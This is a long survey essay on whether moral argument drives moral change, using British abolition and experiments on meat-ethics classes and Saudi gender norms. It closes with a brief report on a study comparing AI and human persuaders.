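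The revolt in Jamaica came closer to Parliament's vote for emancipation in the summer of 1833. Just after Christmas in 1831, Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, led tens of thousands of enslaved people in revolt. Troops and militia put down the revolt within weeks, and the authorities executed more than 300 people. White colonists blamed missionaries for the revolt and wrecked their chapels, and some of the missionaries then went to Britain to speak against slavery.

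Given the timing, the revolt probably made Parliament act sooner, because it gave even indifferent members a reason to fear the consequences of keeping slavery. But the revolt can't have been enough on its own, since earlier revolts in Barbados in 1816 and Demerara in 1823 had not brought emancipation, and the Reform Act changed the Commons between this revolt and emancipation.

Appiah's mechanism explains little about these revolts. Davis stresses that the honor of white colonists depended on treating enslaved people as having none. Enslaved people could not shame a planter, but they could make his property dangerous and expensive to hold. According to Brown, none of the leading British abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted, and nearly all expected them to keep working on the plantations once free.

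### Davis's objections

Davis, who spent his career on the history of slavery, thinks Appiah has partly filled a gap in the explanation of abolition. After historians rejected Williams's explanation, they were reluctant to return to the older, self-congratulatory story in which British virtue triumphed over greed. The same politicians who voted for abolition tolerated slavery in India and sent orphans to work in the Lancashire mills. Honor helps to explain why such men might have acted on this one issue. But Davis has several objections to the rest of Appiah's account, and they are stronger here than in the case of dueling.

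He disputes the premise that the moral arguments were old. For millennia, he says, people all over the world accepted slavery with hardly any protest. Aristotle, Augustine, Aquinas and the major philosophers of the Renaissance treated it as a necessary part of an imperfect world. John Locke, the philosopher of liberty, defended slavery in the New World. Even the Quakers, apart from a few protesters, owned and traded slaves until 1758–1761, when they resolved to stop.

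Davis may understate the earlier doubts about slavery. Brown points out that Roman and medieval law long treated slavery as contrary to nature, while allowing it as a human convention. In the sixteenth century the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish crown's right to enslave Native Americans. But these critics objected to particular abuses or to the enslavement of particular peoples. Hardly anyone before the eighteenth century made the argument that mattered to the abolitionists, that slavery was wrong everywhere and people should abolish it.

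One of the main defenses of slavery also collapsed at about that time. Lawyers had long held that a soldier who captured an enemy in a just war could kill him, so enslaving him was an act of mercy. In the mid-eighteenth century, critics, above all the French philosopher Montesquieu, made this argument look ridiculous, since it plainly did not describe how Africans came to be on the slave ships. Defenders could then say little except that slavery made Britain rich. Appiah treats an appeal to necessity as a sign that a practice is headed for condemnation. In this case, the defenders appealed to necessity partly because they had recently lost an argument.

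Davis also says that large numbers of people in Britain, France and America first encountered antislavery arguments in the late eighteenth century. In February 1788 Wedgwood sent some of his medallions to Franklin and wrote, in a letter quoted in Margolin's *And Freedom to the Slave*, that the subject was "daily more and more taking possession of men's minds".

Davis also thinks Appiah misses a change in how people saw suffering. Quakers, then Methodists, and then evangelicals in the Church of England taught that slavery was a sin, while a wider culture of compassion made cruelty harder to ignore. William Wilberforce, who led the cause in the Commons, came to believe that God had given England slavery as a target for a crusade to revive its faith. Davis calls this change "a virtual revolution in moral perception". A person who has always known that slaves are whipped can come to find whipping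 unbearable, and so change his mind about something, without hearing anything new.

Brown was more skeptical of this position when he wrote *Moral Capital* than he is now. He told Asterisk that the new value people placed on strong feeling deepened an existing dislike of slavery. He warns that antislavery also encouraged the new compassion. For example, the campaign against whipping slaves helped turn opinion against whipping in the Royal Navy. If the new compassion was partly a result of antislavery, it explains less of the campaign's success.

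Appiah also leaves out the organizations that abolitionists learned from. British charities had already raised money and public support to reform prisons, found hospitals and care for abandoned infants, and supporters of the radical politician John Wilkes had shown that the public could petition Parliament in large numbers. Davis also mentions the close ties between American and British abolitionists, whereas Kaufmann and Pape say that persuasion across borders played virtually no part. Both can be right, because American Quakers helped start the movement but British politics determined its outcome.

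Finally, Davis objects to explaining any large event by one cause. He accepts that honor, in the sense of respect and dignity, mattered to the whole movement, but he calls its origins "clearly multicausal" and says historians cannot get evidence of the leaders' actual motives. That last point applies to his own explanation too. A letter or speech can show that Wilberforce appealed to God and to national honor, but not which moved him more. The dates, votes and signatures are better evidence, and they support the view that argument, feeling, organization and political luck were all necessary, and that honor helps explain why the cause became so popular.

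### How far the arguments had got by 1780

By 1780 Britain had reached only the first of the four stages between an argument and a changed practice. Benezet had published the case against slavery, and the Quaker John Woolman had done so as early as 1754. Granville Sharp was making the same case in London, where in 1772 he and a few allies had helped win a court ruling that an owner could not ship an enslaved man out of England by force. But the argument had not spread far. Wilentz describes Sharp and those like him in 1776 as a "tiny handful" and says there were no growing calls in London to stop the slave trade. The northern American colonies were further along. Between 1767 and 1775 colonists there produced a wave of antislavery petitions, sermons and pamphlets unlike anything in Britain, and some of their legislatures began to act soon afterward.

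Brown argues that many Britons already felt uneasy. He gives examples of people who learned about the slave trade, were horrified, and did nothing, and says the campaign made visible "what everybody knew but didn't want to think about". This is compatible with Davis's claim because the two are talking about different things. Sugar buyers knew in a general way that slavery was brutal, but most had probably not heard anyone say that Britain could stop the trade and that they could help by signing a petition or drinking their tea without sugar.

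Once people heard this, a great many agreed quickly. The committee first met in 1787, and five years later 390,000 people had signed petitions and the Commons had voted to end the trade. After that the delay came from Parliament, first from the Lords and then from governments friendly to the planters. Gentlemen who fought duels, by contrast, had heard the arguments against the practice for more than two centuries, agreed with them, and carried on. Of the three histories, slavery therefore gives the weakest support to Appiah's claim that everyone knew the moral case and ignored it.

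Abolition also faced different obstacles from the campaign against dueling. Honor sustained dueling, so an officer who agreed that it was wrong could lose his career by acting on that belief, and a change in the honor code could help to end the practice. Slavery depended on property, force and votes in Parliament. A Manchester weaver who agreed that it was wrong could sign a petition without losing anything. Most of the planters never came to feel ashamed, and they gave up slavery when Parliament outlawed it and paid them.

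## Accounts that credit argument, protest and practical trial

Most British planters lost their slaves in the 1830s without conceding that slavery was wrong. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks we should expect this of people who hold power over others, however good the arguments against them. She uses the history of abolition to explain how a society's moral beliefs improve. Like Appiah, she gives argument less credit than philosophers usually do, but she emphasizes protest and practical trials of new arrangements, while he emphasizes honor. Several other philosophers think argument did more than either of them allows.

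### How power distorts moral belief

Anderson thinks the right moral rules are ones that everyone living under them could agree to. Whether people can accept a rule is partly a question of fact, so she doubts that philosophers can settle it just by thinking. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she calls moral thought experiments "simulated deliberation". People often deliberate carefully about a real choice and then regret it, and she sees no reason to trust them more when the choice is imaginary.

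Power makes these mistakes worse, through a mechanism that Tam describes in detail and then criticizes in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*. People with unchecked power over others get what they demand whether or not they are entitled to it, so they find it hard to tell what they are entitled to. When a moral principle threatens their position, they bend the principle or the facts until it no longer applies to them. They may not notice that they are doing this, and nobody they have to listen to will point it out.

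Anderson's example is Nicolas de Condorcet, a French Enlightenment thinker who opposed slavery and accepted that it violated universal human rights. But he imagined that people freed all at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that their masters could teach them to handle freedom responsibly. He therefore proposed gradual emancipation, which would have kept many people enslaved for decades. Yet he wanted women to have equal rights immediately, arguing that the existing rules violated their rights. Anderson infers that he was biased about slavery.

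Condorcet might have expected more disorder from emancipation than from votes for women. Anderson could reply that this expectation was itself biased, since Condorcet was far from the colonies and gave the job of moral teacher to men who had raped and murdered the people they owned. One case can't settle this, but it shows how a person can hold the right principle and still reach the wrong verdict.

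### Why the Golden Rule settled so little

In a 2015 address to the American Philosophical Association, Anderson argued that the standard methods of moral philosophy did little to correct American defenders of slavery. Abolitionists appealed to the Golden Rule and to the equality of all people before God. Slaveholders could accept both principles but dispute how they applied. Many claimed that slaves were happier than wage workers in the North, whose employers laid them off in a recession. A slaveholder who believed this could answer the Golden Rule by saying that he would rather be a slave than starve in a northern city.

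Anderson thinks the behavior of the people concerned was much better evidence. Slaves kept escaping to the North, while no stream of free workers went south to become slaves. This is itself a very good argument, but unlike the Golden Rule, it relies on a fact that slaveholders did not control. So Anderson's case counts much more against arguing from general principles alone than against arguing from evidence.

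Even good evidence can fail with a biased audience. In 1851 a Louisiana physician proposed that slaves ran away because of a mental illness.

### Protest as a source of moral knowledge

Anderson uses "contention" to mean the ways people reject the rules they live under, from petitions and boycotts to strikes, escapes and revolts. She thinks contention improves moral belief in two ways.

Protest makes powerful people pay attention to criticism they can ignore as long as life goes on as usual. Anderson says that southern segregationists were happy to talk forever. Boycotts and blocked streets made talking to them worthwhile.

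Protest also gives people information. In the French Caribbean and the American South, according to Tam's summary, slaves escaped, broke tools and defended themselves, which made their masters' abuses hard to overlook. Authorities responded by granting some rights, such as Saturday afternoons off and a formal way to complain. Many white abolitionists thought slavery was wrong mainly because it was cruel, and wanted to protect its victims. Black abolitionists corrected them by demanding full legal and political rights.

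But people can give in to pressure without learning anything. Anderson told the Prindle Institute for Ethics that northern companies pressed their southern department stores to desegregate because they were "starting to look bad". This concern for reputation and profit fits Appiah's account at least as well as hers. Drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, Tam adds that many southern restaurants and hotels would have made more money by serving everyone. They refused because other whites expected them to, and some later lobbied for the law that banned discrimination. Protest may have let these owners do what they already preferred, without correcting a moral mistake.

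### Experiments in living

Anderson's other method is the experiment in living, in which people try a new arrangement and find out whether they can accept the results. The phrase comes from John Stuart Mill, and the idea that ethics should learn from experience, as science does, comes from the American pragmatist John Dewey.

Abolition led to several such experiments. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, examines how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States replaced slavery with free labor. White observers saw that freed people produced less and refused to work long hours, and many concluded that freed people were unfit for freedom. Anderson instead attributes this behavior to freed people growing food for their own families, recovering from injuries and avoiding bosses. White Americans admired men who worked for themselves but called former slaves lazy for doing the same.

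The result of an experiment in living depends on who judges it. By the planters' standard, emancipation in the British West Indies went badly because sugar production fell. Anderson responds that everyone affected should help design and interpret the experiment. She argues that freed people won more freedom by contesting the terms of their labor than they would have had if the a priori arguments of many white abolitionists had decided the matter.

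Practical trial can also count against a reform. Prohibition revealed harms, such as organized crime, that the arguments about alcohol had not made vivid enough. But a trial can end because powerful people dislike the result, as when Napoleon restored slavery in French colonies that had abolished it.

### Judging a change by how it came about

We think abolition was progress because we think slavery is wrong, but a slaveholder could have used the same reasoning to call slavery's return progress. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes to avoid this circularity by evaluating the process that led to the change. If people changed their minds by learning, for example by reducing bias or testing an arrangement in practice, we have some reason to think the new view is better.

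Blunden and Lane (2024), in *Vindicating universalism*, explain the idea by comparison with medicine. Suppose a company claims that its new drug works and points to patients who got better. Those patients might have recovered anyway, or the company might have mentioned only the ones who recovered. We trust the claim more if it comes from a trial in which neither doctors nor patients knew who was getting the drug. We can see that this method is better without knowing whether the drug works. In the same way, Anderson thinks we can see, without first assuming that slavery is wrong, that an inquiry including the slaves is better than one run by their owners. She adds that the improved method makes its conclusions more reliable but not certain.

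Blunden and Lane object that Anderson's method assumes moral universalism, their term for the view that all human beings have equal moral status. She writes that "the key to moral insight is receptiveness to others in their full humanity", which requires us to treat everyone as having that status. For most of history, people did not hold this view. A survey they cite of about 64,000 people in 60 countries found that support for treating strangers and insiders alike still varies widely. An ancient slaveholder could say that Anderson's method had decided the question before the inquiry began.

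Anderson might reply that she needs only a weaker assumption, that slaves know more than their owners about what slavery is like. Their testimony does show that they suffer, but to conclude that slavery is wrong, we also have to assume that their suffering counts. Her method therefore works best against people who, like Condorcet, already accept some form of equality but make excuses for ignoring it.

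Blunden and Lane also try to support universalism by arguing that universalist norms help large societies of strangers cooperate, for instance in markets and welfare states, and do so best when people sincerely believe in them. They offer this as a reason for confidence in universalism and explicitly not as a moral justification. It is a rather weak reason in the case that matters most here, because eighteenth-century Britain had flourishing markets in which strangers cooperated and also ran the largest slave trade in the world. A society can gain from cooperating with some strangers while it exploits others by force.

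Their history does contain a useful warning about argument. In early modern Europe, they say, thinkers such as Descartes began to base human worth on a capacity for reason that everyone has. People who wanted to treat others unequally then had to justify it, and they soon produced justifications such as theories of racial hierarchy and claims that some peoples were at a less advanced stage of history. The demand for better arguments led to more sophisticated defenses of inequality as well as better criticism of it.

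### Too few cases, and people who can't protest

Anderson's evidence comes mainly from slavery and its aftermath, with some from the American civil rights movement. That is little evidence for a general account of how moral beliefs improve, and her account fits even the British part of that evidence badly.

Tam points out that most people in the British movement were white Britons speaking to other white Britons. Former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano and Ottobah Cugoano formed the Sons of Africa and published important books, but they were a small minority. Britain's defenders of the slave trade mostly avoided the moral question and talked about commerce, so protesters had few moral rationalizations to correct.

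Tam concludes that the British public already knew slavery was wrong but kept quiet because of its expectations about what it meant to be British. The abolitionists succeeded by what she calls "We"-reasoning, in which members of a group argue with one another about what their shared commitments require. Both sides said they were defending British freedom, by which the merchants meant the freedom to trade and the abolitionists meant freedom from arbitrary power. The abolitionists cited the 1772 court ruling as proof that slavery was foreign to English law, and Tam notes that they called the planters "colonials". Her account is close to Appiah's account of national honor, except that for Tam honor gives people reasons as well as a motive.

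But one of Tam's sources undermines her claim that the public already knew slavery was unjust. She quotes Robert Bisset, who wrote in 1805 that even when the English were most zealous about their own freedom, nobody who fought arbitrary power had doubted that enslaving Africans was just. If Bisset was right, these people had failed to apply their own principle to Africans, rather than seeing the injustice and suppressing what they knew. An argument could correct that failure of moral reasoning.

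Footbinding is a harder case for Anderson. It hurt small girls most, and they could not organize. Many of the campaigners against it were men, yet the practice ended. Countries have also passed laws to protect animals and young children, and some have laws meant to protect people not yet born, though none of these groups has protested. Moral beliefs can therefore improve without protest by the victims.

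Anderson could say that other people can speak for those who can't speak for themselves, and that an animal struggling to escape a trap gives us the same kind of evidence as a slave running north. That seems right. But Condorcet also spoke for people who had no part in the discussion, and he got their interests badly wrong. So participation by the people affected is the best safeguard we know of, and we should be less confident of our verdicts where it isn't possible.

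Protest by people with little power can also leave out people with even less. The Kikuyu who defended genital cutting against the Church of Scotland were colonial subjects resisting a powerful institution, but the girls had little say on either side of the dispute.

### Pleasants on what people can imagine doing without

Nigel Pleasants, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, agrees that moral argument was not enough to end slavery, but he doesn't think bias was the main obstacle. For most of slavery's history, he says, people accepted it as natural, necessary and inevitable because practical barriers kept them from imagining that they could do without it.

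A Bristol merchant in 1700 might have agreed that sugar slavery was cruel, just as he would have agreed that war and poverty were, without expecting any of them to be abolished. Telling him again that slavery was cruel would have been pointless, because he needed to see how the world could run without it.

Pleasants (2018), in *The Structure of Moral Revolutions*, draws on Wittgenstein and Kuhn to develop a general account. Ordinary people share an everyday moral practice, much as scientists share a framework, and some of its assumptions are so basic that nobody thinks to question them. According to Klenk and colleagues, Pleasants holds that a moral revolution starts when dissidents do question them. People eventually come to see the matter differently, as someone looking at an ambiguous drawing suddenly sees a rabbit instead of a duck.

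If this is right, making people kinder or cleverer would not have been enough to expose slavery as wrong. Pleasants discusses proposals to improve people in these ways in *Would Aristotle have seen the wrongness of slavery* (2018). He agrees with supporters of biomedical moral enhancement that people today fail to recognize or act on some large moral problems, but he thinks their remedy is misconceived.

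The account explains well why Quakers turned against slavery in Pennsylvania but made no headway in Barbados. It explains the timing less well. English employers had paid wages for centuries before 1787, so the existence of an alternative can't explain why the movement began then. Abolition also didn't depend on the alternative working as promised. Parliament freed the slaves despite the planters' warnings about free labor, and those warnings proved largely right.

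Abolition therefore depended on enough people believing that Britain could manage without slavery, and someone had to persuade them. Abolitionists argued that free labor would prove superior and that slavery would wither once the slave trade stopped. These were arguments about what was feasible, and some were wrong. Pleasants's point that moral argument was insufficient is plausible, but it leaves a large role for other kinds of argument.

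### Did injustice help to end slavery?

Cohen (1997), in *The Arc of the Moral Universe*, makes a bolder claim on behalf of morality, that the injustice of slavery was one of the causes of its end. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Slaves, like everyone else, have basic interests in material well-being, in running their own lives, and in being treated with dignity.
2. Slavery is unjust because it sacrifices these interests, so that slaves could not reasonably agree to it.
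3. For the same reason, slaves resist. Owners have to spend money on guards and punishment, and slave societies are weaker when they compete or fight with others.
4. Some people who are not slaves recognize the injustice, and they act against slavery partly because of it.

Cohen wrote the first draft for a 1986 symposium on moral realism, the view that moral facts exist independently of what anyone believes. If injustice has effects in history, that gives realism some support, because things that don't exist can't cause anything.

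An obvious objection is that the word "unjust" adds nothing to the explanation in the third step. Slaves revolted because they were hungry, beaten and unfree, and a historian can say so without mentioning justice. Cohen's defender can answer that a glass can break both because of its molecular structure and because it is fragile, since the structure makes it fragile. In the same way, slaves could revolt both because of how they were treated and because slavery was unjust, since the treatment made it unjust.

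The history gives the argument mixed support. Haiti supports it, because slaves there made slavery impossible to maintain. But slavery lasted for thousands of years despite resistance, and the British system was expanding when Parliament attacked it. In Britain, the argument therefore depends mostly on its fourth step, in which people recognized the injustice and acted. That step relies heavily on argument and testimony, since a family in Manchester could not see a plantation.

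### Movements that find new moral ideas

Anderson thinks social movements mainly correct the moral errors of the powerful. Moody-Adams, in *Making Space for Justice*, sees them more broadly as places where people work out what justice requires, and thinks philosophers should learn from them. Her examples run from the abolitionists to #MeToo and Black Lives Matter. In earlier work she argued that moral progress usually means gaining a fuller understanding of an idea people already have. Benezet did something like this when he asked what natural rights implied for Africans.

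A movement can also produce new arguments, which matters for Appiah's claim that the arguments existed before the moral revolutions he studied. In the mid-1970s, American feminists who compared their experiences at work began to speak of "sexual harassment". Women had long suffered it, but without a name for it they found it hard to explain that it was a wrong and not a private misfortune.

Moody-Adams writes about progressive movements, which brings back the circularity that Anderson tried to escape. The campaign for Prohibition was also a social movement, with a moral theory and many brave and thoughtful members. If we count only the movements whose conclusions we accept, social movements will seem to be better moral inquirers than they are.

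### The conditions under which reasoning works

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell offer the most detailed defense of moral reasoning and explain why it often fails. They think people have a general capacity to step back from the rules they live by, ask whether those rules are consistent and justified, and change them. For example, a person who thinks his capacity to reason entitles him to certain rights can notice that a foreigner has the same capacity.

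Whether people use this capacity to include outsiders depends on their surroundings. For much of human evolution, strangers could bring disease, raids and competition for food. Buchanan and Powell think we inherited a flexible response to these dangers, so that people who see signs of threat become hostile to outsiders, while people who are secure can be more generous. Wealth, public health, peace and reliable institutions therefore make people more open to arguments for equality. A demagogue can have the opposite effect, even when there is no real danger, by convincing people that a minority is spreading disease or stealing their food.

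This implies that arguments for including outsiders should do better in safe times than in dangerous ones. British abolition partly fits this prediction. The movement grew quickly in the peaceful years from 1787 to 1792 and stalled when war with France began. But Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807, during the same war, and a fairly secure and prosperous Britain had spent most of the eighteenth century expanding the trade with little public protest. Security seems to make moral argument more likely to succeed, but someone still has to make the argument. The prediction is of little help with dueling or footbinding, where the victims belonged to the same group as the people who kept the practice going.

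### What each account leaves for argument to do

Argument might help people discover that a practice is wrong, justify that judgment, spread it, or enforce it. The accounts differ mostly about which of these it does well.

| Account | Main work of argument | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson | Justifying a verdict with evidence from protest and practical trial | Powerful people who have to answer to the people below them |
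| Pleasants | Raising doubts, and later spreading them | A practical alternative that people can imagine |
| Cohen | Discovering an injustice that exists whether or not anyone notices | Victims whose interests others can recognize |
| Moody-Adams | Discovering what shared ideals require | Movements in which people compare experiences |
| Buchanan and Powell | Discovering and correcting inconsistencies | Security and trustworthy institutions |
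| Tam | Spreading a verdict and holding members to it | A shared identity |

None of them expects argument alone to enforce much, and Tam comes closest only because members of a group can shame one another. They agree with Appiah on this. Their serious disagreement is about discovery. Anderson thinks argument among the privileged is unreliable for this purpose, while Buchanan and Powell are more hopeful.

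The history of British abolitionism gives some support to each side. Benezet and Woolman concluded that slavery was wrong decades before there was a mass movement, largely by applying religious and political principles that their opponents shared. But the movement's leaders took much longer to conclude that slaves should be freed immediately, and did so only after planters had blocked milder reforms. Cugoano, a former slave, had called for the abolition of slavery itself in a book published in 1787. His example fits Anderson's claim about who sees the problem first, although he used argument to make his case to readers.

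## Experiments on what changes people's moral conduct

Experiments can show whether an argument, or a concern for other people's good opinion, changes conduct at all. Researchers give an argument to some people and withhold it from others, or tell half of a group what their neighbors think, and then record what everyone does. These experiments follow people for a year or two at most, concern smaller matters than slavery, and cannot measure how much Wedgwood's medallions did for abolition in the 1780s.

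### Haidt on moral reasoning

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt doubts that argument has much effect. In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), he argues that people reach most moral judgments by quick intuition and then look for reasons to support them. He thinks people reason mostly to defend themselves to others and win allies, much as a lawyer argues for a client. In his view, one person's reasons can still change another person's mind, usually by prompting a new intuition, but people seldom reason themselves out of an intuition when alone.

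Jonathan Haidt's best-known evidence comes from interviews about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using contraception, and come to no harm. Most people condemned them. When the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled out each harm they mentioned, many said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but knew that it was. Edward Royzman and colleagues replied in 2015 that many participants hadn't believed the story's assurance that no harm would follow. Those participants did have a reason for their judgment, but the interviewer had rejected it.

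The philosopher Joshua May replies more broadly in *Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2018). A judgment can come quickly and still depend on reasoning, because people draw many inferences without noticing. The reasoning may also have happened long before. An English child in 1850 probably felt at once that slavery was wrong, partly because adults had spent decades arguing about it. Haidt could accept this, since he allows that people change one another's intuitions. The remaining disagreement is about how often reasons, rather than example or the wish to fit in, cause these changes.

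Haidt's theory fits Appiah's histories, and he accepts nearly all of *The Honor Code* in his review, *In the Eyes of Others* (2010). Peer honor needs an honor world, and his one criticism is that modern Western societies dissolve such groups. The University of Virginia, where he then taught, created its honor system in 1842 for a few hundred sons of planters, with expulsion as the only punishment. By 2010 the university had 21,000 students from all over the world, and expulsion was still the only punishment. Haidt says students who learned of cheating usually did nothing, because expulsion seemed too harsh and the cheating didn't dishonor them personally.

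He gives no figures for either period. But if he is right, reformers today can't rely on honor as the anti-footbinding societies did, even if Appiah is right about the nineteenth century. People may still care what their neighbors think of them, which is easier to test.

### Students who discussed the ethics of meat

In 2010, Appiah suggested four practices that people might condemn in the future, including industrial meat production. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, tested whether teaching students the argument against it changes what they eat. Eric Schwitzgebel expected that it wouldn't. In his earlier research, philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat morally bad, but they reported eating it about as often. Professional ethicists were also no better than their colleagues at giving to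 charity, answering students' emails or staying in touch with their mothers. Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, who is one of the best-known philosophical advocates of vegetarianism, had taught the subject and expected students to buy less meat.

Researchers ran an experiment in four large introductory courses at the University of California, Riverside, in 2017. About half of the discussion groups read a ten-page article by James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed it for fifty minutes with a teaching assistant and received a link to an optional film with footage from factory farms. The other groups did the same with an article by Peter Singer on charitable giving. Of the 1,143 students who took part, 495 had bought food with a campus card, which gave the researchers 13,642 purchases to compare.

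In the meat groups, the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52 to 45 percent, while in the charity groups it stayed at 52 percent. These figures cover only purchases of at least $4.99, a cutoff meant to exclude snacks. About a week after the class, 43 percent of the meat groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, against 29 percent of the charity groups. The researchers estimate that the change in purchases lasted at least several weeks. It came from many students buying somewhat less meat, and from the records only one student seems to have become a vegetarian.

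Most of these students had probably heard arguments for vegetarianism before, but reading one closely and discussing it still changed what people did. This result fits poorly with a strong reading of Appiah.

But the lesson contained more than an argument. All the assistants who taught it were vegetarians, and some told their students so. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical ranged from 27 percent to 59 percent depending on the assistant. Students' opinions accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in how much meat they bought (a correlation of −0.13). Both measures were crude, but one would expect a closer link if the argument had worked mainly by changing what students believed.

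Schwitzgebel suggests that perceived norms may explain why students changed their behavior but professors don't. A professor of ethics conforms to colleagues who eat meat, whatever she concludes in her research. A student whose teaching assistant and classmates speak up for vegetarianism may come to think of it as normal. If so, part of the apparent effect of argument is an effect of social standing.

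Another test in the same study found no difference between students who had the lesson and those who did not. Students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant with well-advertised vegan dishes. Only a third used it, and about 10 percent of the users in each group bought a meal without meat. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2021), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer repeated the experiment with teaching assistants with varied diets, and showed the film to only half of the groups. They also describe a similar trial at Occidental College by the economist Andrew Jalil and his co-authors, in which the lesson was about climate change and health. The Riverside figures in the table cover purchases of at least $4.99.

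| Experiment | Students with purchase records | Share with meat before the lesson | Share with meat after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riverside, 2017 | 495, including the comparison group | 52% | 45% |
| Riverside, 2019 | 113, plus 226 in a comparison group | 51% | 42% |
| Occidental College | 215, including the comparison group | 58% | 54% |

The second Riverside result is encouraging, but it rests on few students, and the comparison group had not enrolled in the courses. With 113 students divided between film and no film, the purchases can't reliably show whether the film mattered. Schwitzgebel and colleagues had hoped to follow students for a year or more, but the pandemic stopped them. Jalil and his co-authors had records for a full academic year, and by the end of it meat purchases had crept back up to roughly their old level.

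Weaker doses of argument have less effect. In *Changing Hearts and Plates*, researchers at a college randomly gave undergraduates either a pamphlet with an appeal to stop eating meat for the sake of farmed animals or one unrelated to diet. They tracked more than 200,000 food purchases and found no significant lasting effect overall. Some groups cut back slightly at first, but the effect wore off within about two months.

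Green, Smith and Mathur (2024), in *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, pooled the most rigorous trials of ways to reduce people's consumption of animal products. The average effect was statistically significant but tiny, about 0.07 standard deviations, and they concluded that no message or method has strong enough evidence to support it. The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate research publicly, commissioned two reviews of the analysis. Drawing on those reviews, David Reinstein (2025), in *Can we do useful meta-analysis?*, judged the work useful but said it had important limitations. The Riverside classes may have done better than average because a required reading and a fifty-minute discussion take much more attention than a leaflet.

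### Arguments for giving money away

The charity groups at Riverside read Singer's argument that it is wrong to spend hundreds of dollars on luxuries when the money could save a poor person's life. Afterwards they reported a weaker intention to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries than the students who had read about meat, averaging −0.33 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.04.

Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that students may have reacted against the challenge. They also offer another explanation, that Singer's readers had a clearer idea of what they would have to give up, because he counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as luxury. Nobody tracked what these students gave to charity. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) looked for earlier evidence and found two economics studies of donations to student charities and two laboratory studies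 of honesty. Together they suggested that teaching ethics had no overall effect, but he thought they were far too little evidence to settle the question.

Matthew Lindauer, Singer and colleagues reported a more hopeful experiment in 2020. Some participants read a version of Singer's best-known argument, that we would save a child drowning in front of us and that distance makes no moral difference. They gave more to charity than those who hadn't read it. The argument did about as well as an appeal featuring a picture of a single child in need, and the researchers could not show that combining the two worked better than either alone.

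That result counts against the view that only feeling moves people to give. But an argument about a drowning child also makes readers picture one, so the experiment can't fully separate reason from emotion. It also measured a single decision to donate rather than a habit of giving.

### What Saudi men thought other men thought

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) studied Saudi men who, like British duelists, faced the judgment of their peers. Most of the men were wrong about what their peers would think.

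In 2017 fewer than 15 percent of Saudi women had jobs, and husbands often had the final say on whether their wives could work. The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and brought them together in groups of 30 from the same area. On average, each man knew 15 of the other 29. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then offered a prize for guessing how many others in the room had agreed, and about three-quarters of the men guessed too low.

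Half of the men, chosen at random, then saw the true figure for their group. Every man next chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that matches women with jobs. Among the men who had not seen the figure, 23 percent chose the service. The share was 9 percentage points higher among those who had seen it, and the increase came from men who had underestimated their neighbors' support.

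Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men and reached about three-quarters of the original sample. Among those who had seen the figures, 16 percent said that their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the rest. About 6 percent of the first group said that their wives had gone to an interview, compared with 1 percent of the second. The study was too small to show whether more of the women had found work, and it relied on the husbands' reports.

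They also ran a comparable experiment with about 300 women who had expressed interest in a one-day job making survey calls from home. A survey company offered them a choice between that job and one interviewing people in malls for 20 percent more pay. Of the women who received no extra information, 18 percent chose the mall job. Among a randomly selected group who first heard that 82 percent of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home, 33 percent chose it, and more of them turned up to do the work. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at King Saud University, largely confirmed that Saudis underestimate this support. But the students' answers followed a markedly different pattern on questions about how mothers' work affects their families, so the misperception may not extend to everything people believe about working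 women.

This is good evidence that fear of other people's disapproval can hold back a change most people already want. It supports Appiah's explanation of why dueling lasted and Mackie's of why footbinding did. It gives less support to the idea that honor can replace agreement on the moral question. The figures encouraged the men because 87 percent had already come to approve of women's working in some other way. Sign-ups also rose among the 65 men who disapproved, but the group was too small to tell whether this was more than chance.

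Accurate information about one's peers can also reinforce a bad practice. An English officer in 1785 who learned how many of his fellow officers would shun him for refusing a duel might well have become more willing to fight.

### AI systems as persuaders

Abolitionists needed people to write pamphlets and knock on doors. AI systems can now do some of this work, and in text they seem to persuade better than professionals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing the two, with 6,923 participants who were not told whether they were chatting with a human or an AI. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, world championship debaters, and canvassers from a British fundraising firm, and they had time to prepare and could win cash bonuses.

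In three of the experiments, people discussed one of ten British policy questions and rated their attitude before and after on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI systems moved attitudes about 6 points further than the debaters or the canvassers did. After debaters were coached by practicing against the AI that had beaten them, the gap was about 4 points.

The most likely reason for the gap is that the AI systems could say more. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived within a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI and shortened its messages to match, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI did no better than a coached debater. Across the different persuaders, the number of checkable claims correlated very closely with how far people changed their minds.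 The rules did slow the humans by barring them from pasting in prepared text or typing while waiting for a reply.

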